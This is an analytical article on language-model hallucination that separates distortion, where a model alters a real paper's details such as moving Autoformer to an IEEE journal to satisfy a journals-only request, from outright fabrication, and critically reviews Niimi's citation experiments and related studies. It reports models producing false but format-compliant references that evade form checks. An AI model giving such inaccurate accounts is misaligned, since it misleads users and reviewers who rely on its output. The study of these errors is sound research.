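# Distortion and fabrication in language model outputs: why a model alters a known fact to fit a format

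## What separates an altered fact from an invented one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers in fluent and confident prose. These errors are usually called hallucinations, but they include quite different kinds. Two kinds matter when a request demands a form or type of answer that the truth does not fit. The model may distort a real thing by changing a detail until it fits, or fabricate something that has no real counterpart.

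In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for well-known journal articles on computer science topics, without search access, and got both altered and invented references. One reference was for Autoformer, a method for forecasting long time series. It had the right four authors, title and year (2021), but placed the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, volume 35, issue 10, pages 1–15. The paper actually appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on pages 22419–22430 of volume 34 of its proceedings. Another reference credited Zhang, Wang and Liu with a 2020 review of privacy-preserving knowledge distillation in the journal *IEEE Access*. That paper does not exist, though the reference looks just as respectable and includes volume and page numbers. Both references came from models in reasoning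 mode, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each kind of error made up a little over a tenth of the output in that mode.

A model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes a probability for every possible token given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions across an enormous body of text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) says that the model acquires grammar, facts about the world and some ability to reason at this stage. Whatever it can recall from training alone, without search or documents, is called its parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has no internal table of references to consult. When it gives the right venue for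 Autoformer, it does so because the name of the NeurIPS proceedings has become a likely continuation of that title and those authors. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, points out that the same process can produce both accurate and inaccurate text.

The request is part of the text so far, so its wording also affects the probabilities. A constraint is any requirement in the request on the form or kind of answer, such as journal articles only, a fixed list of permitted values, or a field that must be filled in. A field is one separately checkable part of a record, such as author, year or venue. Niimi's prompt contained several constraints. It called for journal articles, required the model to fill in every field and add no explanation, and included a schema, which is a formal description of the fields an output must contain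 and the values each may take.

### Five responses to one request

Suppose someone asks a model for a peer-reviewed journal article in machine learning, with author, year, title, journal, volume and pages. This request is broader than any of Niimi's, so records from his paper can illustrate four of the five things a model can do.

| Response | Example | True? | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
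| True and compliant | "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks", *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 24(43), 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Constraint violation | "Informer", proceedings of the AAAI conference 35(12), 2021 | Yes | No, it is a conference paper |
| Abstention | A reply that the model cannot name such an article | Makes no claim about any paper | Supplies no record |
| Distortion | Autoformer, moved to an IEEE journal | Real paper, false venue | In appearance |
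| Fabrication | The knowledge distillation review in *IEEE Access* | No such paper | In appearance |

A checker that tests only form passes the graph network paper, the relocated Autoformer and the nonexistent review, but rejects Informer even though all its details are correct.

Niimi's format gave the model no proper way to abstain, which means saying that the answer is unknown or that the request cannot be met. The closest option was a field for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the paper existed exactly as described. An escape value, which is a permitted entry such as null or "insufficient evidence", would have let the model decline within the schema. Some systems go beyond instructions and enforce the format with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break it. The model then cannot refuse unless the schema contains an escape value.

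A model can also fabricate a value without inventing a paper, person or other item. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models the same question about the same input and varied only the answer format. GPT-5.5 answered honestly in free text, but when the format required a sentiment field, it invented an answer 40 times out of 40. The model had no true value to alter and no evidence for any value.

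### Four conditions for distortion

Niimi counts a record as distorted when the paper exists and its metadata has changed so that it looks like a journal article. That works for sorting outputs, but it leaves open whether the model altered something it knew. A strict definition needs four conditions:

1. a real, identifiable item lies behind the output;
2. at least one detail of that item is wrong;
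3. the model could have given the right detail, in the sense that it reliably does so when nobody imposes the constraint;
4. the change serves the constraint, because the true detail would break it and the false one appears to meet it.

A web search can confirm that Autoformer is a real paper, that the model gave the wrong venue, and that this venue fits the journal-only rule. It is harder to confirm that the model knew the correct venue, NeurIPS. Niimi infers that it did because Autoformer is heavily cited and models tend to reproduce heavily cited papers almost word for word. This is probably right, but he reports no test in which the same model gave the correct venue without the constraint.

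Suppose it could not have. The title and authors were firmly in place, say, and the venue was only a loose association, so that the demand for a journal tipped a guess toward IEEE. The output would be identical, character for character, and the error would be misremembering: a wrong detail about a real item that the model never reliably knew. Misremembering needs no constraint at all. In another of Niimi's records the model put "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks" in the correct journal but gave 2021 and 22(1) for what should be 2023 and 24(43), and left out one of the six authors. The true entry already satisfied the journal-only rule, so the wrong numbers served no requirement. (That the model did not know them is again an inference, this time from thin coverage in the training data.)

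A practical reason to keep the knowledge condition is that altered and invented facts need different remedies. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) note that a model without the fact should consult an outside source or abstain, while one that holds the fact may only need a different prompt. Their experiments also show why knowledge alone does not make an error a distortion. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under one prompt, then gave the Arctic fox under another that asked for entirely factual answers. Such errors occurred in 4 to 24 per cent of the cases where the models had shown that they knew the answer. They are neither misremembering nor distortion, because the model had the knowledge and the right answer would have met the prompt's demands just as well.

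A distorted record can also contain fabricated values. When a model wrongly places Autoformer in an IEEE journal, the paper has no true volume, issue or page numbers there, so the model has to invent them or leave required fields blank. If it invents them, the record as a whole is still a distortion because it describes a real paper, but those three fields are fabricated.

Other researchers use the word distortion differently. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses *certainty distortion* to mean rewriting a supplied text so that its claims sound more or less certain than they were. In these rewrites, there is no constraint that the change helps satisfy.

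### Older divisions of hallucination

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats two distinctions as widely accepted: intrinsic versus extrinsic, and factuality versus faithfulness. Both are similar to the distinction between altered and invented facts, but neither is the same as it.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an early statement of the intrinsic/extrinsic division. For the study, people marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. An error was intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material in the article and extrinsic if it added material not found there. Summarising a report on the 2016 London mayoral race, one system called the candidate Sadiq Khan a former mayor (intrinsic) and another named a Nigel Goldsmith where the article had Zac (extrinsic). The two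 categories resemble distortion and fabrication, but they are defined against a document that the user has supplied. Someone who asks for a journal article supplies none, so the relocated Autoformer and the nonexistent review are both extrinsic. Extrinsic material can also be true, as "2016" was, although the article never gave the year.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, whatever the current facts. A model whose training stopped in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. This definition still puts Niimi's two records in one class, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) likewise groups fabricated facts with wrongly recalled ones. The definition also doesn't establish whether the model knows a fact, since a fact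 can be in the training data without the model being able to recall it. *HalluLens* does test real and nonexistent subjects in separate tasks, but this separates only the questions, and a model asked about real papers can still answer with an invented one.

Huang and colleagues come closest to this distinction. They separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's input or with the answer's own logic. Within factuality they distinguish contradiction (Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone) from fabrication (the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed). Placing Autoformer in an IEEE journal is a contradiction, and the *IEEE Access* review is a fabrication. But the graph network paper with the wrong volume number is also a contradiction, because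 the test compares the output only with the world, not with what the model could recall or what the user required. The scheme also counts the honest answer as a hallucination, just as it does a false one. Citing Informer correctly as a conference paper departs from the instruction, and Huang and colleagues class unintended departures of that kind as "instruction inconsistency", a faithfulness hallucination.

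Confabulation has at least two meanings. NIST uses it for any erroneous or false content that a system presents confidently, which includes both of Niimi's records. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) limits it to errors that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, and cases where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Its definition would therefore cover an invented reference that changes with each attempt, but not a distortion that comes out the same way every time. Because the definition depends on whether an error is stable,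 it could include or exclude both distortions and fabrications.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) do give the knowledge condition its own axis in *HACK*. They object that most taxonomies classify errors by external properties of the output. *HACK* instead sorts errors by whether the model knew the right answer and how certain it was of the wrong one. Every distortion counts as an error despite knowledge, and so does the Arctic fox example, because the scheme ignores constraints.

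The philosophy of memory made a similar distinction earlier. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) describes and criticises a taxonomy by Robins, in which a person who misremembers retains information from a real event but represents it wrongly, while a person who confabulates retains nothing of the event. These errors parallel illusion and hallucination in perception. Robins's misremembering is broader than distortion and would include it. Michaelian objects that a confabulated memory may happen to be true. Similarly, an invented review with a sufficiently generic title could match a real one by luck, and a check of the output would then pass it as correct.

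### Borderline cases

Most hard cases depend on whether a real item lies behind the output, and a workable rule is to ask whether the true parts identify a single item. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 false citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. One credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 piece on reverse-engineering part of GPT-2. This is probably Neel Nanda, who wrote on similar subjects that year, but the title does not exist. His name and the year fit several works, so the citation is a fabrication with a real author attached. Another citation lists nine power-systems engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but its title, volume, issue and page range are all wrong. The nine names and the year are enough to identify the paper, so under the rule this is an altered record, though so little of the original survives that calling it an invention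 would not be absurd.

There is no sharp line between an altered paper title and an invented one. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes titles that replace one technical term with a related one, titles that fluently paraphrase a real one, and titles with no source beyond the general topic. Somewhere along that range, it becomes impossible to identify the original paper from the title.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) separates altered references from fabricated ones differently. Among 9,012 checkable references in 50 survey papers, İlter found 13 fabrications. Nine were "chimeric references", which combine plausible and partly real details to describe a publication that does not exist. İlter separately counts references as altered metadata if they point to an identifiable work but change its title or an author's name. One of the nine chimeras cites Self-Refine, a real 2023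 paper, using the correct identifier but invented authors and a title with "with GPT-4" added. İlter counts it as fabricated because no publication has that title and those authors, which is reasonable in an audit of whether citations can be trusted. The identifier matters more for explaining how the error arose, because it ties the reference to one real paper.

Ansari's set also includes a citation to a 2022 computer-vision paper that does not exist. The same citation appears in the reference list of an early version of someone else's preprint, and Ansari suspects that a model learned it there. The citation is still a fabrication because there is no such paper, but if the model recalled it faithfully from its training data, it would not be a hallucination by the definition in *HalluLens*.

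Even when a citation in a finished paper clearly refers to a real item, it rarely shows whether the remaining conditions hold. Ansari gives the example of a citation to the real paper on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, that omits two authors, adds one, and lists the conference as EMNLP 2023 instead of ICLR 2024. Both venues are conferences, so it is hard to see what requirement the change would have met, and neither the prompt nor the model behind the citation is known.

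## What a model remembers of a fact, field by field

Wrong details about real papers, like those in the MuSR citation, are common even when no rule favours them, because some parts of a reference appear far more often in the training text than others. Blog posts and lecture notes may give a paper's title and first author, but volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. A model can therefore learn a paper's title well and its page range barely at all.

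A weakly learned field rarely looks wrong, because the model has still learned what such fields usually contain. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tracked models during training on biographies. The models first learned the overall distribution of values for each attribute, and only later which value belonged to which person. By analogy, a model could learn the names of the main machine-learning venues, and give a plausible one, without having learned where a particular paper appeared.

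In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted biographies into models' training text a controlled number of times. With well-chosen prompts, they could recover personal details almost every time from an eight-billion-parameter model trained on only 16 copies of a biography. But a model could memorise one fact from a document and miss another.

### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in references. He gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a June 2024 knowledge cutoff, twenty computer-science topics and asked for five "recent academic papers" on each, without search access. The prompt did not restrict the papers to journal articles, and it told the model to leave a field empty if unsure. It still created some format pressure, because it banned explanations and included a schema with a field named "journal".

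Niimi looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

Outsiders can't count how often a paper occurs in GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used the paper's citation count as a proxy. For each real paper, he computed the cosine similarity between the generated record and the true one, where 1 means practically identical. The measure is lenient, since a reference to a paper called "Mega" scored 0.798 despite false co-authors, venue, volume and pages. Across 81 records (two of the 83 real papers are missing), similarity rose with the natural logarithm of citations, with a correlation of r = 0.75. On the fitted line, similarity rises by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in citations.

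Another of his comparisons is weaker than it looks. He split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored each from 0 (no such paper) to 2 (fully correct). The upper half averaged 1.245 and the lower half 0.725. But a nonexistent paper has no citations, so the 17 invented papers presumably all fell in the lower half. If so, the real papers averaged about 1.24 in the upper half and 1.09 in the lower, a much smaller gap.

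Other evidence also suggests some caution about using citations as a proxy for memory. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between memory and citations. This isn't directly comparable with Niimi's 0.75, because the models had at most 72 billion parameters, the papers were recent, and many of the citations came after training. Niimi's sample also leans towards papers GPT-4.1 could produce, since the model chose them itself. In *LLM-Metrics*, the correlation was higher for 2024 papers (0.19) than for 2023 papers (0.06), even though most of the 2024 papers had two citations or fewer when training ended. So citations probably stand in for the general attention a paper gets online. They are somewhat informative about a large group of papers, but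 not very informative about whether a model knows any particular one.

### Is recall near-verbatim above 1,200 citations?

Niimi reports that recall begins to replace guessing once a paper has around 90 citations, and that the model reproduces records almost word for word above about 1,200. In the preliminary version, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), the thresholds are roughly 100 and 1,000, based on the same 100 records.

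The lower threshold comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarities, after rescaling them so that the lowest in the sample is 0 and the highest is 1. The curve reaches 0.5 at 2.360 / 0.523 = 4.51 on the logarithmic scale, or about 90 citations. It rises gradually, from 0.23 at 9 citations to 0.77 at 900.

The upper threshold does not match either fitted curve. The straight line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

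which gives about 0.75 at 1,200 citations, lower than the score of the badly garbled "Mega" record. It reaches 1 only near 20,000 citations. The S-shaped curve gives about 0.80 on its own scale at 1,248 citations, and doesn't reach 0.95 until about 25,000.

The mismatch arises because Niimi did not calculate the upper threshold from a curve. He took the references that came out nearly perfect and noted the least-cited paper among them, which had 1,248 citations. That shows near-perfect recall can happen at this level, but it doesn't show that it is normal. Some very famous records did come out exactly right, including all twelve authors of the Vision Transformer paper (75,567 citations). But about half of the references were to papers with more than 818 citations, and only 15 of the 100 were fully correct, so most references to well-cited papers contained an error. These four are all well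 above the supposed threshold:

| Paper | Citations | True venue and year | GPT-4.1's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generative adversarial networks" | 19,612 | *Communications of the ACM* 63(11), 2020 | *Communications of the ACM* 66(2), 2023 |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks" | 12,218 | NeurIPS 33, 2020 | *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* 11, 2023 |
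| "Switch transformers" | 3,143 | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 23(120), 2022 | NeurIPS 36, 2023 |
| "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" | 2,613 | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* 35(1), 2021 | *Neural Networks* 163, 2023 |

### The order in which fields become reliable

For the 68 partly wrong records, Niimi checked seven fields separately. More heavily cited papers had more correct fields (rank correlation 0.667), and the fields improved at different points:

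| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves steadily from fairly low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves steadily from fairly low counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Near zero until about 1,000 citations |
| Journal or venue | 0.37 | Near zero until about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Erratic even at high counts |
| Volume | 0.25 | Erratic even at high counts |
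| Year | 0.04 | No trend |

Niimi calls this hierarchical memorization. The broad order is plausible, given where each detail tends to appear in text. The method somewhat overstates how accurate titles are, because he decided whether a paper existed mainly by its title. A record with the right authors and a badly wrong title would have been counted as nonexistent and left out of the field analysis.

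The result for years is much less secure. Niimi concludes that years remain "essentially unlearned" and that the model guesses the year from when the topic was most active. But all four records in the table of errors above are dated 2023, which was the example year in his schema, and the prompt asked for recent papers, so the model may have been following the prompt. In the preliminary version, however, Niimi wrote that partly wrong records tended to reproduce the year exactly, along with the title and first author.

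The word "recent" probably also contributed to the errors. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models, and all of them hallucinated a larger share of references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1 per cent overall) than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0 per cent).

A wrong year can also make other fields wrong. In Niimi's schema the year comes before the volume, so once the model has written 2023 for a 2020 paper, the 2023 volume number becomes a likely continuation, and the two wrong fields agree with each other. For the NeurIPS proceedings, the model would write volume 36 instead of 33, and for *Communications of the ACM*, 66 instead of 63.

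*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a partly different order. It collected 108,000 references from nine open models, again from memory and in computer science. Author lists were the least accurate field, followed by venues, while titles and years were the most accurate and about level. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest model, got 13.1 per cent of author lists right, 38.6 per cent of venues, 40.2 per cent of titles and 40.6 per cent of years. These figures include invented papers, so they understate how well the model recalls real ones.

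The studies disagree about authors mostly because they score them differently. Niimi separates the first author from the rest, while Chen and colleagues treat authors as one field. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that even with web search, the models they tested gave the right first author in 90.7 per cent of entries but the right full list in only 79.6 per cent. The disagreement over years is substantive, and Chen's larger sample makes it hard to accept "essentially unlearned" as a general claim.

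Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to predict whether a field was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. The internal signs of a wrong venue therefore seem to differ from those of a wrong title, which fits the idea that a model can remember one field well and another poorly.

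### When similar records merge

Thin coverage can't explain every error, because models get some of the most famous papers wrong too. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". They wrote no such paper, though they did write "Generative adversarial nets" (NeurIPS, 2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2020), and other people have written surveys with similar titles. The output combines the opening of the 2014 title, the venue of the 2020 paper and a subtitle that sounds like a survey's. Niimi matched it to the 2020 paper and counted it as partly wrong, but a stricter auditor might call it a fabrication.

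He calls this memory interference. The same blending can produce a citation that nobody would match to a real paper. When asked about RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and others. Those two surnames appear together on a real marketing paper, the article's title begins like that of a paper by a different team, and the journal is real.

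Niimi compares the process to a Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory in which each stored pattern is like a valley and recall is like a ball rolling into the nearest one. If two valleys are close enough, they can merge, and recall then produces a blend of both patterns. He offers no direct evidence that GPT-4.1 works this way.

There is better evidence that similar facts interfere with one another during learning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers taught a model made-up facts through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. The more the model's internal representations of the new subjects overlapped with those of familiar ones, the more existing knowledge it lost. It lost little when the new subjects had names unlike anything familiar. This supports interference in general, but the Goodfellow record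 might instead come from mixing intact memories during recall.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

Partial recall also occurs with facts other than references. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

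GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning mode they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Obscurity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited, but could directly recall only 84.6 and 63.3 per cent of those facts, respectively.

A wrong detail therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored the right one. The error may still be a failure of recall, since the model does not reliably produce the right detail when asked. Recall can also depend on whether reasoning is turned on. In models built for reasoning, turning it on recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. A test of whether the model could recall a venue would have to use the same reasoning setting as when the error occurred.

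Niimi's exact thresholds come from one model (GPT-4.1), one discipline and 100 English-language references. They are unlikely to carry over to newer models, which probably recall more. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5 did not run a search for 49 of the papers, nearly all highly cited, and still got 85.1 per cent of fields right. Wang and Song (2026) report in *When the Text Is Silent* that three current commercial models recognised 93 to 99 per cent of 995 very famous people. Recall seems likely to stay uneven, since it is also uneven in Calderon's frontier models.

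*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models on questions where the prompt contradicted a memorised fact. The models tended to keep the memorised answer more often when the subject was common in the training data. A request should therefore displace a weakly memorised venue more easily than a well-known title, though the experiment did not test references.

This weakens the inference that a model must have known Autoformer's venue because the paper is heavily cited. GPT-4.1 listed the retrieval-augmented generation paper, a NeurIPS paper with over 12,000 citations, under a journal when no rule required one. The field name "journal" may have contributed to the error, but the same prompt also produced the opposite error, listing "Switch transformers", a journal paper, under NeurIPS. A wrong venue on a real paper therefore does not by itself show that the model altered a fact it knew, even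 if the wrong venue satisfies a journals-only rule.

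## The journal-only experiment

The Autoformer record comes from the experiment that gives the most direct evidence so far that models alter known facts. Niimi examined how reasoning mode affects a model's answers when the model must rely on parametric knowledge and follow a rule that excludes much of its best-known material. Computer science suited the experiment because many of the field's most famous papers are published at conferences, so a request for journal articles excludes many of the papers that a model recalls most easily.

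He concluded that reasoning models "trade honest constraint violations for detection-resistant distortions". Distortions became more common with reasoning, but his figures also imply a much larger rise in apparently genuine journal articles, which he does not mention in his summary.

### Four conditions and 1,000 references

Niimi ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash at their lowest reasoning settings ("none" for GPT-5.2, "minimal" for Gemini) and again at higher ones ("medium" and "high"). He asked for ten peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer-science topics, which gave 250 references per condition and 1,000 in total.

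The schema had a "journal" field but no conference field. Because the prompt also ruled out refusals, a model that could recall only six suitable articles on a topic was not allowed to stop at six.

Niimi and student volunteers checked the references by hand, using Google Scholar. Computer scientists often post a paper on the preprint server arXiv before a journal or conference accepts it, so they also looked for later peer-reviewed versions. They counted distortions, complete fabrications, and constraint violations, where the reference gave a conference or arXiv as the venue.

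Each reference also received an authenticity score on the 0-to-2 scale from Niimi's GPT-4.1 study. The journal-only rule does not affect this score, so a correctly cited conference paper gets a 2.

Niimi calls the violations honest, but they are honest only in that the venue given is correct. The Informer record had the AAAI proceedings where a journal should go, with no note that the paper broke the rule, and the format did not allow one.

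### What changed with reasoning

These are the error rates, as percentages of the 250 references in each condition:

| Error | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | p | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any constraint violation** | 74.8 | 13.2 | < 0.001 | 66.0 | 26.0 | < 0.001 |
| Conference paper | 64.0 | 11.6 | < 0.001 | 57.6 | 24.0 | < 0.001 |
| arXiv preprint | 10.8 | 1.6 | < 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.0 | < 0.01 |
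| **Any distortion** | 4.8 | 10.8 | < 0.05 | 6.8 | 12.8 | < 0.05 |
| Conference paper to journal | 2.8 | 9.2 | < 0.01 | 4.4 | 10.0 | < 0.05 |
| arXiv preprint to journal | 2.0 | 1.6 | not significant | 2.4 | 2.8 | not significant |
| **Complete fabrication** | 8.0 | 10.8 | not significant | 6.0 | 12.0 | < 0.05 |

The fabrication rate given here for GPT-5.2 without reasoning is 8.0 per cent, but the published table gives 8.8. Elsewhere Niimi counts 20 nonexistent papers out of 250, which is 8.0 per cent, and the increase he prints for that row, 2.8 percentage points, also fits 8.0. The 8.8 figure is almost certainly an error, although he repeats it in the text.

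The fall in violations is by far the largest effect. Distortion roughly doubled in both models, and nearly all of the increase came from conference papers. Fabrication doubled in Gemini, but the rise in GPT-5.2, from 20 papers to 27, could easily be due to chance.

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if reasoning had no effect. The test treats the 250 references in a condition as independent, although ten of them share each topic. If references on the same topic had a correlation of 0.05, the 250 would carry roughly as much information as 172 independent references (250 / (1 + 9 × 0.05)). The p-value for the rise in distortion would then be about 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Gemini. However, both conditions used the same topics, which could make the reported p-values too large.

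The evidence is stronger when the models are pooled. Distortions rose from 29 out of 500 to 59 out of 500, and the p-value stays below 0.01 after the same correction. So reasoning probably increased distortion with this prompt, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

The authenticity scores moved in opposite directions:

| References scoring | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
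|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fully correct) | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |
| 1 (real paper, some detail wrong) | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
| 0 (no such paper) | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Mean score | 1.480 | 1.556 | 1.572 | 1.372 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.2's mean rose by 5.1 per cent and Gemini's fell by 12.7 per cent. These scores also make it hard to accept Niimi's claim that the models maintain factual accuracy without reasoning. At the lowest setting, 110 of GPT-5.2's references (44 per cent) and 92 of Gemini's (37 per cent) were partly wrong or invented.

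Most of the partly wrong references were not distortions. If every distortion received a score of 1, GPT-5.2 produced 78 references with some other wrong detail without reasoning and 30 with reasoning. With reasoning, it had 48 fewer of these ordinary errors but 15 more distortions. Gemini's ordinary errors did not fall, with 60 at the minimal setting and 65 at the high one.

Niimi found that 25 of the 57 fabrications with reasoning were surveys and 19 named IEEE journals. He argues that these choices make the journals-only rule easier to satisfy, since a broad journal such as *IEEE Access* publishes on almost any topic and a survey title needs little beyond the topic's name. But surveys are also common among computer science journal articles, so a journals-only request could make survey titles more likely in both genuine and invented references. The share of surveys among the genuine articles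 would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Where the violations went

Niimi reports each error as a share of all 250 references, which makes it hard to see how often a model relabelled a conference paper when it produced one, or what replaced the violations that disappeared. The figures below show both. They were calculated here from his counts, on the assumption that no reference has more than one type of error.

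| Derived measure | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real papers not from journals (violations + distortions) | 199 | 60 | 182 | 97 |
| Share of these relabelled as journal articles | 6.0% (12) | 45.0% (27) | 9.3% (17) | 33.0% (32) |
| References with none of the three errors | 12.4% (31) | 65.2% (163) | 21.2% (53) | 49.2% (123) |

The relabelling rate makes his case look stronger than the original table does. GPT-5.2 relabelled almost half of the real conference papers and preprints it cited when it used reasoning, compared with about one in 17 when it didn't.

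The last row supports the opposite conclusion. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 154 fewer violations, but only 15 more distortions and 7 more fabrications. The other 132 (86 per cent of the fall) correspond to additional references with none of the three errors. For Gemini, violations fell by 100, distortions and fabrications each rose by 15, and references with none of these errors rose by 70. These are net changes, so they do not show what happened to any particular paper.

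The large gap between the lowest settings and reasoning remains even if the error counts overlap. The checkers might have counted a reference twice if it named a conference and also described a nonexistent paper. Even if they did this for every fabrication at the lowest settings, only 20.4 per cent of GPT-5.2's references and 27.2 per cent of Gemini's would have none of the errors, compared with 65.2 and 49.2 per cent with reasoning.

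A reference with none of the three errors can still be wrong. The graph network record would be one example, because it named the right journal but had the wrong year, volume and issue. The authenticity scores do put bounds on the number of fully correct journal articles. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave 166 fully correct references, of which at most 33 were conference papers or preprints, so at least 133 were journal articles. Without reasoning, it gave at most 31 fully correct journal articles. The same calculation for Gemini gives at least 58 with reasoning and at most 53 without, so its improvement might be very small when every detail has to be right.

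Reasoning has a mixed effect for someone who discards any reference that names a conference or arXiv. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 leaves this person with 63 references, of which 49 per cent appear to be genuine journal articles. With reasoning, it leaves 217, of which 75 per cent do. Gemini's list grows from 85 references to 185, but the share that appear genuine rises only from 62 to 66 per cent. The number of false references that survive the filter also rises, from 32 to 54 for GPT-5.2 and from 32 to 62 for Gemini. Niimi is right to worry about these, since readers can no longer spot them by looking at the venue. His summary is misleading mainly because it omits the larger number of apparently good references that came with them.

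Better recall is one plausible source of the extra journal articles. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B, and asked factual questions that mostly did not require multi-step reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once, whatever the number of samples, and in some cases nearly twice as likely.

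Part of the gain came from generating more text before the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6 per cent of one set of questions correctly with reasoning off, and 26.2 per cent when Gekhman and colleagues replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Real reasoning helped more, apparently because the model wrote down related facts that made the answer easier to recall. If this carries over to references, reasoning could help a model recall less prominent journal articles that it would otherwise miss. However, reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

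### Did the models know the true venues?

The 59 relabelled references in the reasoning conditions are altered knowledge only if the models could have given the true venues. Niimi did not test whether they could. He relied on high citation counts, but GPT-4.1's error with the retrieval-augmented generation paper shows that a high citation count does not guarantee that a model can give the true venue.

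The rise in distortion does not show that the models altered venues they knew, because reasoning also made both models name journals much more often. A model that remembers venues poorly might attach the wrong journal to a real paper in a fixed proportion of the references where it names a journal. The number of apparent distortions would then rise with the number of journal names. The derived figures are compatible with this explanation. Among references that looked like journal articles, the distorted share fell with reasoning from 19 to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 20 to 17 per cent for Gemini.

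The increase in the relabelling rate has a similar alternative explanation. If reasoning helps a model exclude papers whose conference it can identify, a larger share of the remaining non-journal papers will be ones whose venue it gets wrong, which would raise the rate. This can't fully explain the increase, since GPT-5.2 with reasoning still listed 29 conference papers under their conferences, but it could account for much of the difference between 6 and 45 per cent.

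Niimi's interpretation may still be right, because a model that recalls "NeurIPS" and then writes "IEEE Transactions" to comply would also produce these totals. The Autoformer record seems to fit this explanation better than most alternatives, since its authors, title and year are all correct and its false venue follows the rule, but it is only one record.

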